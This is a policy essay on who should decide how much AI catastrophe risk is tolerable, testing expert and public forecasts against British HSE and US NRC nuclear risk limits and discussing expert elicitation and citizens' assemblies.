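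Someone who defers to experts can resist this conclusion by counting the harm the rule would do, since AI experts also expect large benefits from AI. If the rule delayed by a year medical advances that would save 500,000 lives a year, it would cause about three times as many deaths as it prevented. This is a fair reply, and Breyer's sewage example has the same form. It may also be why most AI researchers don't favour slower progress, despite their median estimate of a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. But the reply depends on an estimate of the medical benefits, which is no better tested than the estimate of the risk.

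Other ways to resolve this are less convincing. Sunstein wanted policy to follow statistical evidence, and there are no statistics on human extinction. That distinguishes AI from car crashes, but much less from reactor disasters, because experts there also had to calculate the odds of something that had never happened. Anyone who dismisses AI experts for lack of data should also have given less weight to the experts who were calm about a nuclear catastrophe.

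Social influence could explain why some AI experts are alarmed, as a sceptic might argue, but it could also explain why others are relaxed. Sunstein described how people with little first-hand knowledge adopt the beliefs of those they trust, others go along to protect their reputations, and like-minded groups grow more extreme as they talk. He thought experts were vulnerable too. AI researchers interviewed in 2025 said that runaway AI was discussed regularly inside the companies, while talking about it in universities risked ridicule. A regulator therefore can't discount only one group's views on this ground.

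Letting the public's judgments lead also raises a question of consistency. Slovic defended the public's fears as reasonable judgments of value, yet he listed radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as hazards that society responds to too little. He can seem to trust the public's judgment only when people are afraid.

Medical consent offers a defence of treating public refusal and public acceptance differently. A patient may refuse an operation for any reason, including a bad one, but must know the risks before agreeing to it. On this model, people who fear AI may refuse it without showing that they understand it, but people's acceptance counts for little if they don't know how risky many AI researchers think it is. A regulator would therefore have to inform people before relying on their acceptance. The model is less convincing when a refusal affects everyone, because a majority that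 refuses a technology also denies it to people who want it, whereas a patient who refuses surgery bears the consequences alone.

### Experts who work for the companies

The firms that a regulator would have to control employ many of the people who know most about advanced AI. Sunstein acknowledged an "affiliation bias" among toxicologists, whose beliefs tended to suit their employers. This did not trouble him much, because toxicologists differed from the public far more than they differed from each other. His reasoning doesn't always apply to AI, since academic experts' confidence in AI companies was closer to the public's than to company staff's.

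It is harder to tell which way employers' interests bias their staff's risk estimates in AI than in the chemical industry. A toxicologist at a chemical firm had an obvious reason to call the product safe, but an AI engineer's warning may either hurt or help her employer's business. A regulator who knew the direction of the bias could correct for it, but an AI regulator would first have to guess the direction.

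The conflict of interest matters more when experts judge how much risk is tolerable than when they estimate the risk. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of extinction at 10%, holds shares that will make her rich if her company succeeds, and thinks somebody else would build the technology if she resigned. Staying in her job may be sensible for her. Her estimate is still evidence about the risk, but her willingness to live with it is not evidence of what people without shares should accept. In Fischhoff's terms, her estimate is an expert opinion, while her willingness to accept the risk is the opinion of an expert.

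The independent officials Breyer wanted would help. He cited Americans' high confidence in the military as proof that an insulated elite can earn trust. But the most important evidence about AI comes from models that companies haven't released, and officials would depend on the companies for that evidence unless the law let officials inspect the models. An elected ombudsman would have the same problem and would also need protection from campaign money.

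### Experts who disagree a hundredfold

In the Forecasting Research Institute's joint project, the worried forecasters put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. A rule that cost $1 million for each life saved on the worried group's estimate would cost about $167 million per life on the sceptics'. Telling a regulator to follow the experts therefore settles very little until someone decides which experts to follow.

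Advocates of expert control can answer that this is normal. Shrader-Frechette wrote that virtually all risk experts accept that their analyses typically err by factors of 10,000 to a million. In 2002, by her account, the International Atomic Energy Agency found that the US government's radiation figures for a planned nuclear waste store in Nevada were uncertain by a factor of at least 100 million. She argued that such figures should not decide policy alone. If she is right about the errors, a spread of 167 is rather small, and AI is no worse a subject for expert judgment than waste storage. Her general figure is hard to check, however, because the review cites no study for it.

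An estimate of 20% also can't be more than five times too low, since no probability exceeds 100%, but it could be thousands of times too high. Even so, a regulator who thought each side equally likely to be right would use the average of the worried side's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12%, or about 10%. If the regulator gave the worried side only one chance in ten of being right, the figure would still be about 2.1%, nearly 18 times the sceptics' estimate.

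This reasoning gives more influence to anyone who names a large number, so a regulator would need an independent reason for the weights it gives each side. Forecasting records don't provide one yet, because participants' short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to their long-term risk estimates. In practice, the choice of which experts to appoint would determine the weights. Sjöberg's ombudsman could at least require the regulator to publish the range of estimates and explain that choice, whereas under Breyer's plan the public would have to trust the civil servants to do so.

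### People with no vote

People who live near a waste dump can vote, protest or sue. Shrader-Frechette opened her 1991 book with residents who put nails on Michigan highways to stop the state from burying contaminated cattle, and others who dug trenches across the road to an Illinois landfill. A catastrophe caused by an American AI company could kill people anywhere, and Americans are about 4% of the world's population. If an imposed risk needs consent to be legitimate, American voters are only a small share of the people who would have to consent.

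Getting consent from people in every country should be the hardest problem for consent theorists, because their principle gives a farmer in Nigeria the same claim to be asked as a resident of California. Nobody can ask eight billion people individually, and letting any one of them veto a risk would forbid nearly everything. Governments could reach an agreement instead, but that would be a poor substitute for consent where governments don't consult their people.

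One advantage of expert control is that an analyst told to count every death will include foreigners, who have no say in the decision, while voters may care mostly about themselves. Whether the analyst gets that instruction is a political decision. Fischhoff noted that every measure of risk treats the people in its categories as equals, whether or not they benefit from the technology or help to set policy. A measure that counts only deaths within one country excludes billions of people before anyone calculates a probability.

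### Whether people know what they would tolerate

Letting the public set the tolerance assumes that people already have one to report. Fischhoff warned that answers to unfamiliar and complicated questions may be poorly thought through and liable to change. The public's estimates of extinction risk have depended heavily on whether researchers asked for a percentage or for odds. A regulator that asked for the highest acceptable risk in both forms could get answers just as far apart, with no obvious basis for choosing between them.

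Recent events would also change the answers. Sunstein noted that sales of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then fall steadily as memories fade, although the ground is no safer. A regulator that followed opinion in this way would tighten AI rules after each incident and loosen them in quiet years, when companies might be building more dangerous systems.

Economists often try to avoid such problems by looking at what people do. If workers who know a job is dangerous and have other options take it for an extra $1,000 a year, that suggests how much extra pay makes up for the danger. The method can't work for an AI catastrophe. Using a chatbot every day may show that someone finds it useful, but it doesn't show that she accepts a 5% chance of extinction, because the chance would be the same if she stopped.

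Fischhoff thought it better to break a hard question into simpler ones and combine the answers, or to give people time, discussion and unfamiliar points of view before they answer. Either approach would produce a more considered judgment of tolerable risk than a telephone poll, but from far fewer people. Sunstein doubted that participation would calm anyone, because bad news destroys trust more easily than good news builds it, and he feared that discussing technical dangers would frighten people. This is less of a concern where the experts are already more frightened than the participants.

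### Whether estimating and valuing can be separated

A division of labour works only if estimating a risk is separate from deciding how much it matters. Fischhoff himself thought the two could never be completely separated. He borrowed an example from coal mining, where accidental deaths per ton of coal had fallen a great deal over 30 years while deaths per worker had risen slightly, because each miner dug more coal. A government that needs a certain amount of coal might prefer the first figure, and a union leader the second. Both figures are correct, but whether mining has become safer depends on which one is used.

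The choice of which harms to count matters even more for AI, because surveys have asked about outcomes ranging from an accident with 50 deaths to human extinction, and some include a permanent loss of human power that might kill nobody. A regulator that counts only deaths assumes, perhaps without noticing, that a permanent takeover by machines would do no harm if nobody died.

Adding up expected deaths also involves a value judgment. An accident certain to kill 50 people and a one-in-16-million chance of 800 million deaths both come to 50 expected deaths. The experts of 1979 would probably have rated them equally risky. Many of the lay people would not have, and no fact about either event could show them to be mistaken.

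Safety testing also involves value judgments. Fischhoff observed that scientists who test many chemicals on small samples will miss more of the dangerous ones but raise fewer false alarms. Suppose an AI model does something dangerous in 5% of attempts. A test with 20 attempts would miss the behaviour 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and a test with 100 attempts would miss it less than 1% of the time. An engineer who runs only 20 attempts saves time and money but accepts a greater chance of releasing a dangerous model. This decision looks technical, and people outside the company may never hear of it.

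Some economists and lawyers have doubted that the estimating stage is scientific. Pollak (1995) questioned this in *Regulating Risks*, his review of Breyer's book, and *Government Risk Regulation* argues that so little is known about many hazards that assessors have to fall back on conventions. AI has hardly any settled conventions yet, so each survey organiser in effect invents them.

Some disagreements are still about facts rather than values. As Sunstein pointed out, someone who thinks that homicide kills more Americans than suicide is wrong. The chance that a given model will help an amateur make a virus also has a true answer, even if it is hard to find. Facts and values can be separated only partly, but doing the work in a better order can separate them further. Elected representatives could first choose which harms to count, including who counts as a victim and over what period. Experts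 would then estimate those harms and state the conventions they used, before the representatives decide what to tolerate.

There is also an argument for keeping experts' calculations at the centre even if they are not entirely neutral. *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (Kahan and Slovic, 2006) argued that people's cultural outlooks pervade popular beliefs about risk. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006), a longer reply to Sunstein, accepted that the best defence of his programme might be that calculating costs and benefits stops risk law from becoming a contest over whose way of life the state endorses. Kahan and his colleagues still preferred to look for democratic procedures that are both rational and respectful of different outlooks. The defence is weaker for AI than for, say, guns or nuclear power, at least for now. Among American local officials, at least, the two parties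 had moved closer together on regulating AI by 2023.

### What each position would have a regulator do

The positions recommend different actions depending on which group is more worried, and AI offers examples of both cases.

| Who leads | The public is more worried, as about lost jobs | Experts are more worried, as about a serious AI accident or attack by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (Breyer, Sunstein) | Keep to the experts' priorities, explain the evidence, and give ground where a loss of trust would wreck the policy | Regulate more strictly than voters ask, provided that the benefits of the rule exceed its costs |
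| The public (Slovic, Shrader-Frechette) | Share the decision with the people affected and take their refusal seriously, even if experts expect little harm | Tell people what the experts fear, and don't treat their calm as consent until they have heard it |
| Both, with divided tasks (Fischhoff, Sjöberg) | Check that the experts' estimate covers the harm people fear, then apply the public's tolerance to it | Apply the public's tolerance to the experts' higher estimate |

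If experts estimate the risk and the public decides how much risk to tolerate, the regulator can reach a decision that neither group would have made alone. Suppose experts put the risk from an AI project at 10% and would accept up to 15% for its benefits, while the public puts it at 1% and would accept up to 2%. Each group would approve the project by its own numbers. A regulator that combined the experts' estimate with the public's tolerance would refuse it, since 10% is above 2%.

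The opposite can also happen. If the public thought the risk was 5% and would accept 2%, it would refuse the project, but if experts estimated the risk at 0.1%, the regulator would approve it over the public's objection. This is roughly the dispute over nuclear power, where the division of labour gave Breyer and Sunstein much of what they wanted. AI could easily produce the earlier case, because the experts who see a greater chance of a serious accident also expect greater benefits, and may tolerate more risk to get them.

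People may change how much risk they say they would tolerate when they learn that experts disagree with their estimate of the risk. Someone who believes she already lives with a 1% risk may have said she would accept at most 2% because that is comfortably above 1%. If she learned that experts estimate 10%, she might demand that the project stop, or she might decide that a 10% risk is bearable because she has apparently been living with it. The regulator would have to ask her again after showing her the experts' figure, and explain why it was treating the second answer as the better one.

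## How a regulator could use both groups' judgments

In the 1980s, British and American nuclear regulators also had uncertain expert estimates and a worried public, and each published figures for how much risk a reactor may impose on people nearby. A regulator could compare experts' forecasts of an AI catastrophe with those figures, though the figures may not suit a risk of that kind.

### The British limits

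In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield finished a public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work in Great Britain, publish the levels of nuclear risk it considered tolerable. Until then, according to HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), people had tended to treat the size of industrial risks as a matter for experts. HSE produced a first version of that document in 1988, invited comments, and revised it after a second inquiry, at Hinkley Point, examined it closely.

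HSE distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk when they are willing to live with it in return for some benefit and are confident that somebody is controlling it properly. They accept a risk when they will take it more or less as it is. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended this scheme from nuclear power to other industrial hazards.

| One person's chance of being killed by the hazard in a year | Region | What follows |
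|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 for the public, or 1 in 1,000 for workers | Unacceptable | The activity must change or stop, whatever its benefits |
| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable | The operator must reduce the risk further until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the gain |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | The operator usually needs to do little more |

At the time, the average Briton had about a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of dying in a traffic accident and about a 1 in a million chance of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home.

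HSE says these limits "rarely bite" because a hazard that puts individuals in that much danger has usually alarmed the public already, and public concern often matters more to the decision. HSE also accepts that society may reject a risk that experts think is under control, either because most people doubt that operators will always follow the safety measures or because they think no one should take the risk at all.

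HSE has a separate rule for disasters. It regards the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. That limit comes from a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where people lived near several hazardous installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged that the risk was just tolerable after improvements.

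### The American safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started work on its safety goals after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. According to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), the commission's advisory committee on reactor safety drafted trial goals in 1980, and two workshops in 1981 brought in people from industry, universities and public interest groups. At one workshop, the participants split into three panels, one on quantitative goals, one on qualitative goals, and one on economic, ethical and sociopolitical questions. The panels were an attempt to separate facts from values, which Fischhoff thought could never be done completely.

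In February 1982 the commission published proposed goals for public comment. One was that people living near a plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health. To make this measurable, it proposed that the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Accidents then killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans each year, so the limit was about 5 in 10 million a year. The commission also proposed limiting cancer deaths caused by a plant to 0.1% of cancer deaths from all other causes, and keeping the chance of a large-scale core melt below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year.

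The commission revised the goals in 1983 in response to comments from its advisory committee, the industry and the public. It dropped a phrase saying that risks to society should be "as low as reasonably achievable". It also limited the main use of cost-benefit analysis to plants that failed one of the goals, so a plant that met them all would not have to consider further improvements on cost-benefit grounds. But it extended the goals from accidents to normal operation and added that nuclear power should not add significantly to society's other risks. The 0.1% figures and the core-melt figure stayed the same.

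After a two-year trial, NRC staff found the goals generally consistent with several past decisions, though the result depended on how the staff applied the goals and treated uncertainty. The commission adopted a final version of the goals in 1986.

In its 1980 draft, the advisory committee proposed giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, using a "risk aversion" coefficient of 1.2. Used as an exponent, this would make 800 million deaths in one event count about 60 times as heavily as the same number of separate deaths. The 1982 proposal did not include the idea. The lay groups of 1979 had given extra weight to disasters in a similar way, and a regulator could use such a coefficient to build that preference into a calculation that experts then carry out.

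### Testing the forecasts against the limits

In the ninth wave of LEAP, in June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. HSE's limits are yearly, so the first step is to convert these into a yearly rate. If the danger is the same every year, the rate is

−ln(1 − *p*) ÷ years,

where *p* is the probability for the whole period. From June 2026 to the end of 2100 is about 74.5 years. The 2% then gives about 2.7 in 10,000 a year, and the 10% gives about 1.4 in 1,000 a year.

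The second step is to find the risk to one person. A catastrophe, as LEAP defines it, kills more than a tenth of humanity. If a tenth die and everyone is equally likely to be among them, each person's yearly risk is about 2.7 in 100,000 with slow progress and 14 in 100,000 with rapid progress. HSE's upper limit for the public, 10 in 100,000, lies between the two.

The XPT's median forecasts of extinction by 2100, 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, also fall on either side. Nearly everyone dies in an extinction, so the second step is unnecessary. Spread over the 78 years from 2022, the experts' median is a risk of 39 in 100,000 a year and the superforecasters' is 4.9 in 100,000.

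Both groups also gave figures for 2030 and 2050, so we can check the assumption of a constant rate. The table shows one person's yearly risk of death per 100,000, calculated separately for each period.

| Forecast | Up to 2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress (catastrophe) | 1.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress (catastrophe) | 22 | 21 | 11 | 14 |
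| XPT AI experts (extinction) | 2.5 | 54 | 39 | 39 |
| XPT superforecasters (extinction) | 0.01 | 1.5 | 7.0 | 4.9 |

On the same scale, HSE's lower limit is 0.1 and the NRC's goal for prompt deaths is 0.05. The LEAP experts' verdicts do not depend on assuming a constant rate, since the slow-progress row stays below the upper limit of 10 throughout and the rapid-progress row stays above it. The XPT experts' verdict does, because their estimate is a quarter of the limit for the years up to 2030 and more than five times the limit for the following two decades. A yearly limit suits a chemical plant because inspectors can close the plant when it becomes too dangerous. It suits AI less well if the decisions that make the 2030s dangerous are made in the 2020s, when the yearly risk still looks tolerable.

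These figures assume that a catastrophe kills one in ten people. That is the minimum for a LEAP catastrophe, so the true risk to each person must be higher. If the average catastrophe killed more than about 37% of humanity, even the slow-progress row would exceed the limit for the whole period. The calculation also omits AI disasters that kill less than a tenth of humanity.

The two LEAP rows come from the same experts, so a regulator choosing between them must judge how fast AI will progress. The limit corresponds to a 7.2% chance of catastrophe by 2100. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the experts' medians would reach that limit once the regulator thought rapid progress was about 65% likely. The XPT rows come from different people answering the same question, so the verdict depends on whom the regulator believes.

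In HSE's scheme, the slow-progress row and the superforecasters' row fall in the tolerable region, where an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The superforecasters' figure for the years to 2030, which is close to the yearly risk of being killed by lightning, is the only one below HSE's lower limit and the only one that meets the NRC's goal.

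The AI Impacts survey's 10% estimate can't be tested this way, because the question had no end date and covered more than deaths. A regulator would get more useful answers by asking experts to estimate deaths within a stated period.

### A limit made for one site

HSE's rule for disasters gives a different verdict when a regulator applies it to LEAP's smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts' 62% chance works out to about 1 in 25 a year, and the public's 35% to about 1 in 57. HSE's limit for 50 deaths is 1 in 5,000 a year. The experts' figure is about 200 times that limit and the public's about 90 times, so the verdict is the same whichever group's judgment the regulator uses.

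That result reflects the rule's narrow scope more than the risk from AI. HSE wrote the rule for a single site, whereas LEAP's question covered the whole world and counted purely financial damage as well. Commercial aviation would fail the same test, since an airliner crash kills more than 50 people somewhere in most years. HSE warns that the rule may not be valid even for burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

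But the rule is still relevant to the larger event. Even if progress is slow, the LEAP experts' yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2.7 in 10,000. That is higher than the 2 in 10,000 that HSE allows at one site for an accident that kills 50 people, and the catastrophe would kill over 800 million. A common way to extend such a rule is to lower the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. A regulator could then tolerate a catastrophe of this size only once in about 80 billion years. Every group's forecast, including the superforecasters', implies a far higher frequency.

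Only the more worried forecasts therefore exceed the British limit on individual risk, while all the forecasts fail the British rule for disasters when it is extended in this way. A regulator that used only the individual limit would treat the death of a tenth of humanity as no worse than the same number of separate deaths.

Both rules also leave open whether the regulator is measuring the risk from each company or from the whole industry. HSE assesses a site or a pipeline as a whole. If a regulator treated each AI company as a separate site, and five companies contributed equally to the rapid-progress figure of 14 in 100,000, each would impose a risk of 2.8 in 100,000 and pass, but the people exposed would still face 14 in 100,000. A limit for AI would have to apply to the industry's total, and someone would have to divide that total among companies in different countries.

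The American goals also leave out sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material, because the NRC saw no basis for measuring those risks. The equivalent for AI is deliberate misuse, the most common worry among the researchers in the UCL survey, so a regulator that copied the exclusion would leave out much of what people want it to control.

### Who sets the tolerated risk now

No government appears to have set a numerical limit for the risk of an AI catastrophe, and developers make most of the decisions about how much risk is tolerable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework covered harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The frameworks' thresholds are based on what a model can do, not how likely it is to kill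 anyone, so they can't be compared directly with HSE's limits.

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But the Act gives no figure for how much risk is too much, and under the EU's code of practice, companies define and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. LEAP's participants disagreed about whether governments would use these kinds of powers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters who expected an early restriction on a model's release saw Article 93, whose powers took effect in August 2026, as the earliest plausible trigger. Others thought governments would usually regulate how people use a model rather than whether a company may release it, and that voluntary restraint,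 such as Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, would replace state action.

Some American states have passed their own laws. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and how they use outside assessors. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage. A law that required audits would go further, because an outsider would check the company's account. But if auditors check only whether a company has followed its own framework, the company still decides how much risk to tolerate.

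### What people say they want

In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Because the question mentioned slower development, the support means more than approval of safety in general. But the question did not mention how strict the standards should be, so people who would accept a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and people who would accept only 1 in a billion could both have supported the requirement.

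The same poll offered four options on pace. It found that 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In December 2024, the AI researchers whose answers Portfolio reported had split almost evenly between faster, current and slower progress, with 34% choosing slower. The questions and dates differ, and the summer's incidents came between them, so the gap between the public's combined 77% and the researchers' 34% does not measure disagreement precisely. Still, a regulator would probably set a faster pace if it asked researchers than if it asked the public.

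Under HSE's definition, a risk is tolerable only if it brings a benefit worth having and people have confidence in whoever controls the danger. In Quinnipiac's poll, just over half of Americans expected AI to do them more harm than good, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Judging by those answers, most Americans would not regard the risk from AI as tolerable in HSE's sense, even if its probability were low. A company or regulator could therefore make the risk more tolerable without lowering its probability, by earning trust or spreading the benefits more widely. A regulator should be wary of this, because public relations might have the same effect.

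### Combining expert estimates

The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends that officials take explicit steps to involve the public alongside their technical analysis of a risk. Regulators have a method for each, but neither was designed for a risk where experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100.

For estimates, a regulator can use structured expert elicitation, which aims to draw out each expert's judgment in a form that others can check. The NRC used it in a study of severe accidents at five American nuclear plants, published in 1990. The organisers chose panels for particular questions, such as how a containment building would behave after a core melt, and trained the members to state probabilities. The experts discussed the evidence, then gave their estimates separately, with reasons. The organisers averaged the estimates with equal weights.

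The study's questions concerned physical processes that engineers could partly test or simulate, an advantage that a study of AI risk would lack. Its panels judged individual steps in an accident rather than the chance of the whole disaster. An AI regulator could break the problem up in a similar way, asking separately how soon certain capabilities will arrive, whether safeguards will hold and how governments will respond. But there is no agreed list of steps, and the car mechanics' experiment suggests that experts will give too little weight to whatever the list leaves out.

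Averaging also favours high estimates. Giving the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters equal weight produces a 1.69% chance of extinction by 2100, which is about 22 in 100,000 a year and more than twice HSE's upper limit. Giving the experts' median 15% of the weight would be enough to push the average over the limit. An equally weighted geometric mean gives 1.07%, or about 14 in 100,000 a year, which is also over the limit. A regulator should not rely heavily on these figures, because they combine two medians and assume a constant annual rate.

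A variant developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke weights experts by how well they answer test questions whose answers the organisers already know. The regulator can then justify its weights, provided that skill on the test questions carries over to the real ones. The XPT's results give little reason to expect that for AI, so weights based on test questions about benchmarks might be precise but uninformative.

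### Asking a citizens' assembly

A regulator could use a citizens' assembly to find out how much risk the public would tolerate. Organisers choose members to resemble the population, give them evidence and opposing arguments, and let them deliberate before they decide. This is close to what Fischhoff recommended for questions that people haven't thought through.

In 2017, South Korea asked a panel of 471 citizens whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, after the government had suspended work on them. The members studied the issue for about a month and met for a three-day discussion. At the start, 36.6% wanted construction to resume, 27.6% wanted it to stop and 35.8% were undecided. By the end, 59.5% wanted it to resume and 40.5% wanted it to stop, and the government restarted the work. Yet 53% wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power in the long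 run. The members seem to have judged the two reactors, on which the builders had already spent a great deal of money, separately from whether the country should rely on nuclear power.

Such a panel would be harder to use for a decision about AI. The Korean members lived in the country that would get the electricity and bear most of the danger, and they could answer yes or no. An assembly on AI in one country would be deciding partly for people elsewhere, possibly about companies its government can't control. The organisers would also have to choose which experts to call, and choosing between one who puts the risk at 20% and one who puts it at 0.12% could determine the outcome before the members met.

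Even a well-run assembly would struggle to name a tolerable probability of catastrophe, because the figure would probably depend on the answer format. The members could instead say which conditions a company must meet before it releases a model, and how those conditions should change if the chance of catastrophe were ten times higher or lower. A regulator could then give the assembly the experts' full range of estimates and ask whether any of its conditions depended on a particular estimate.
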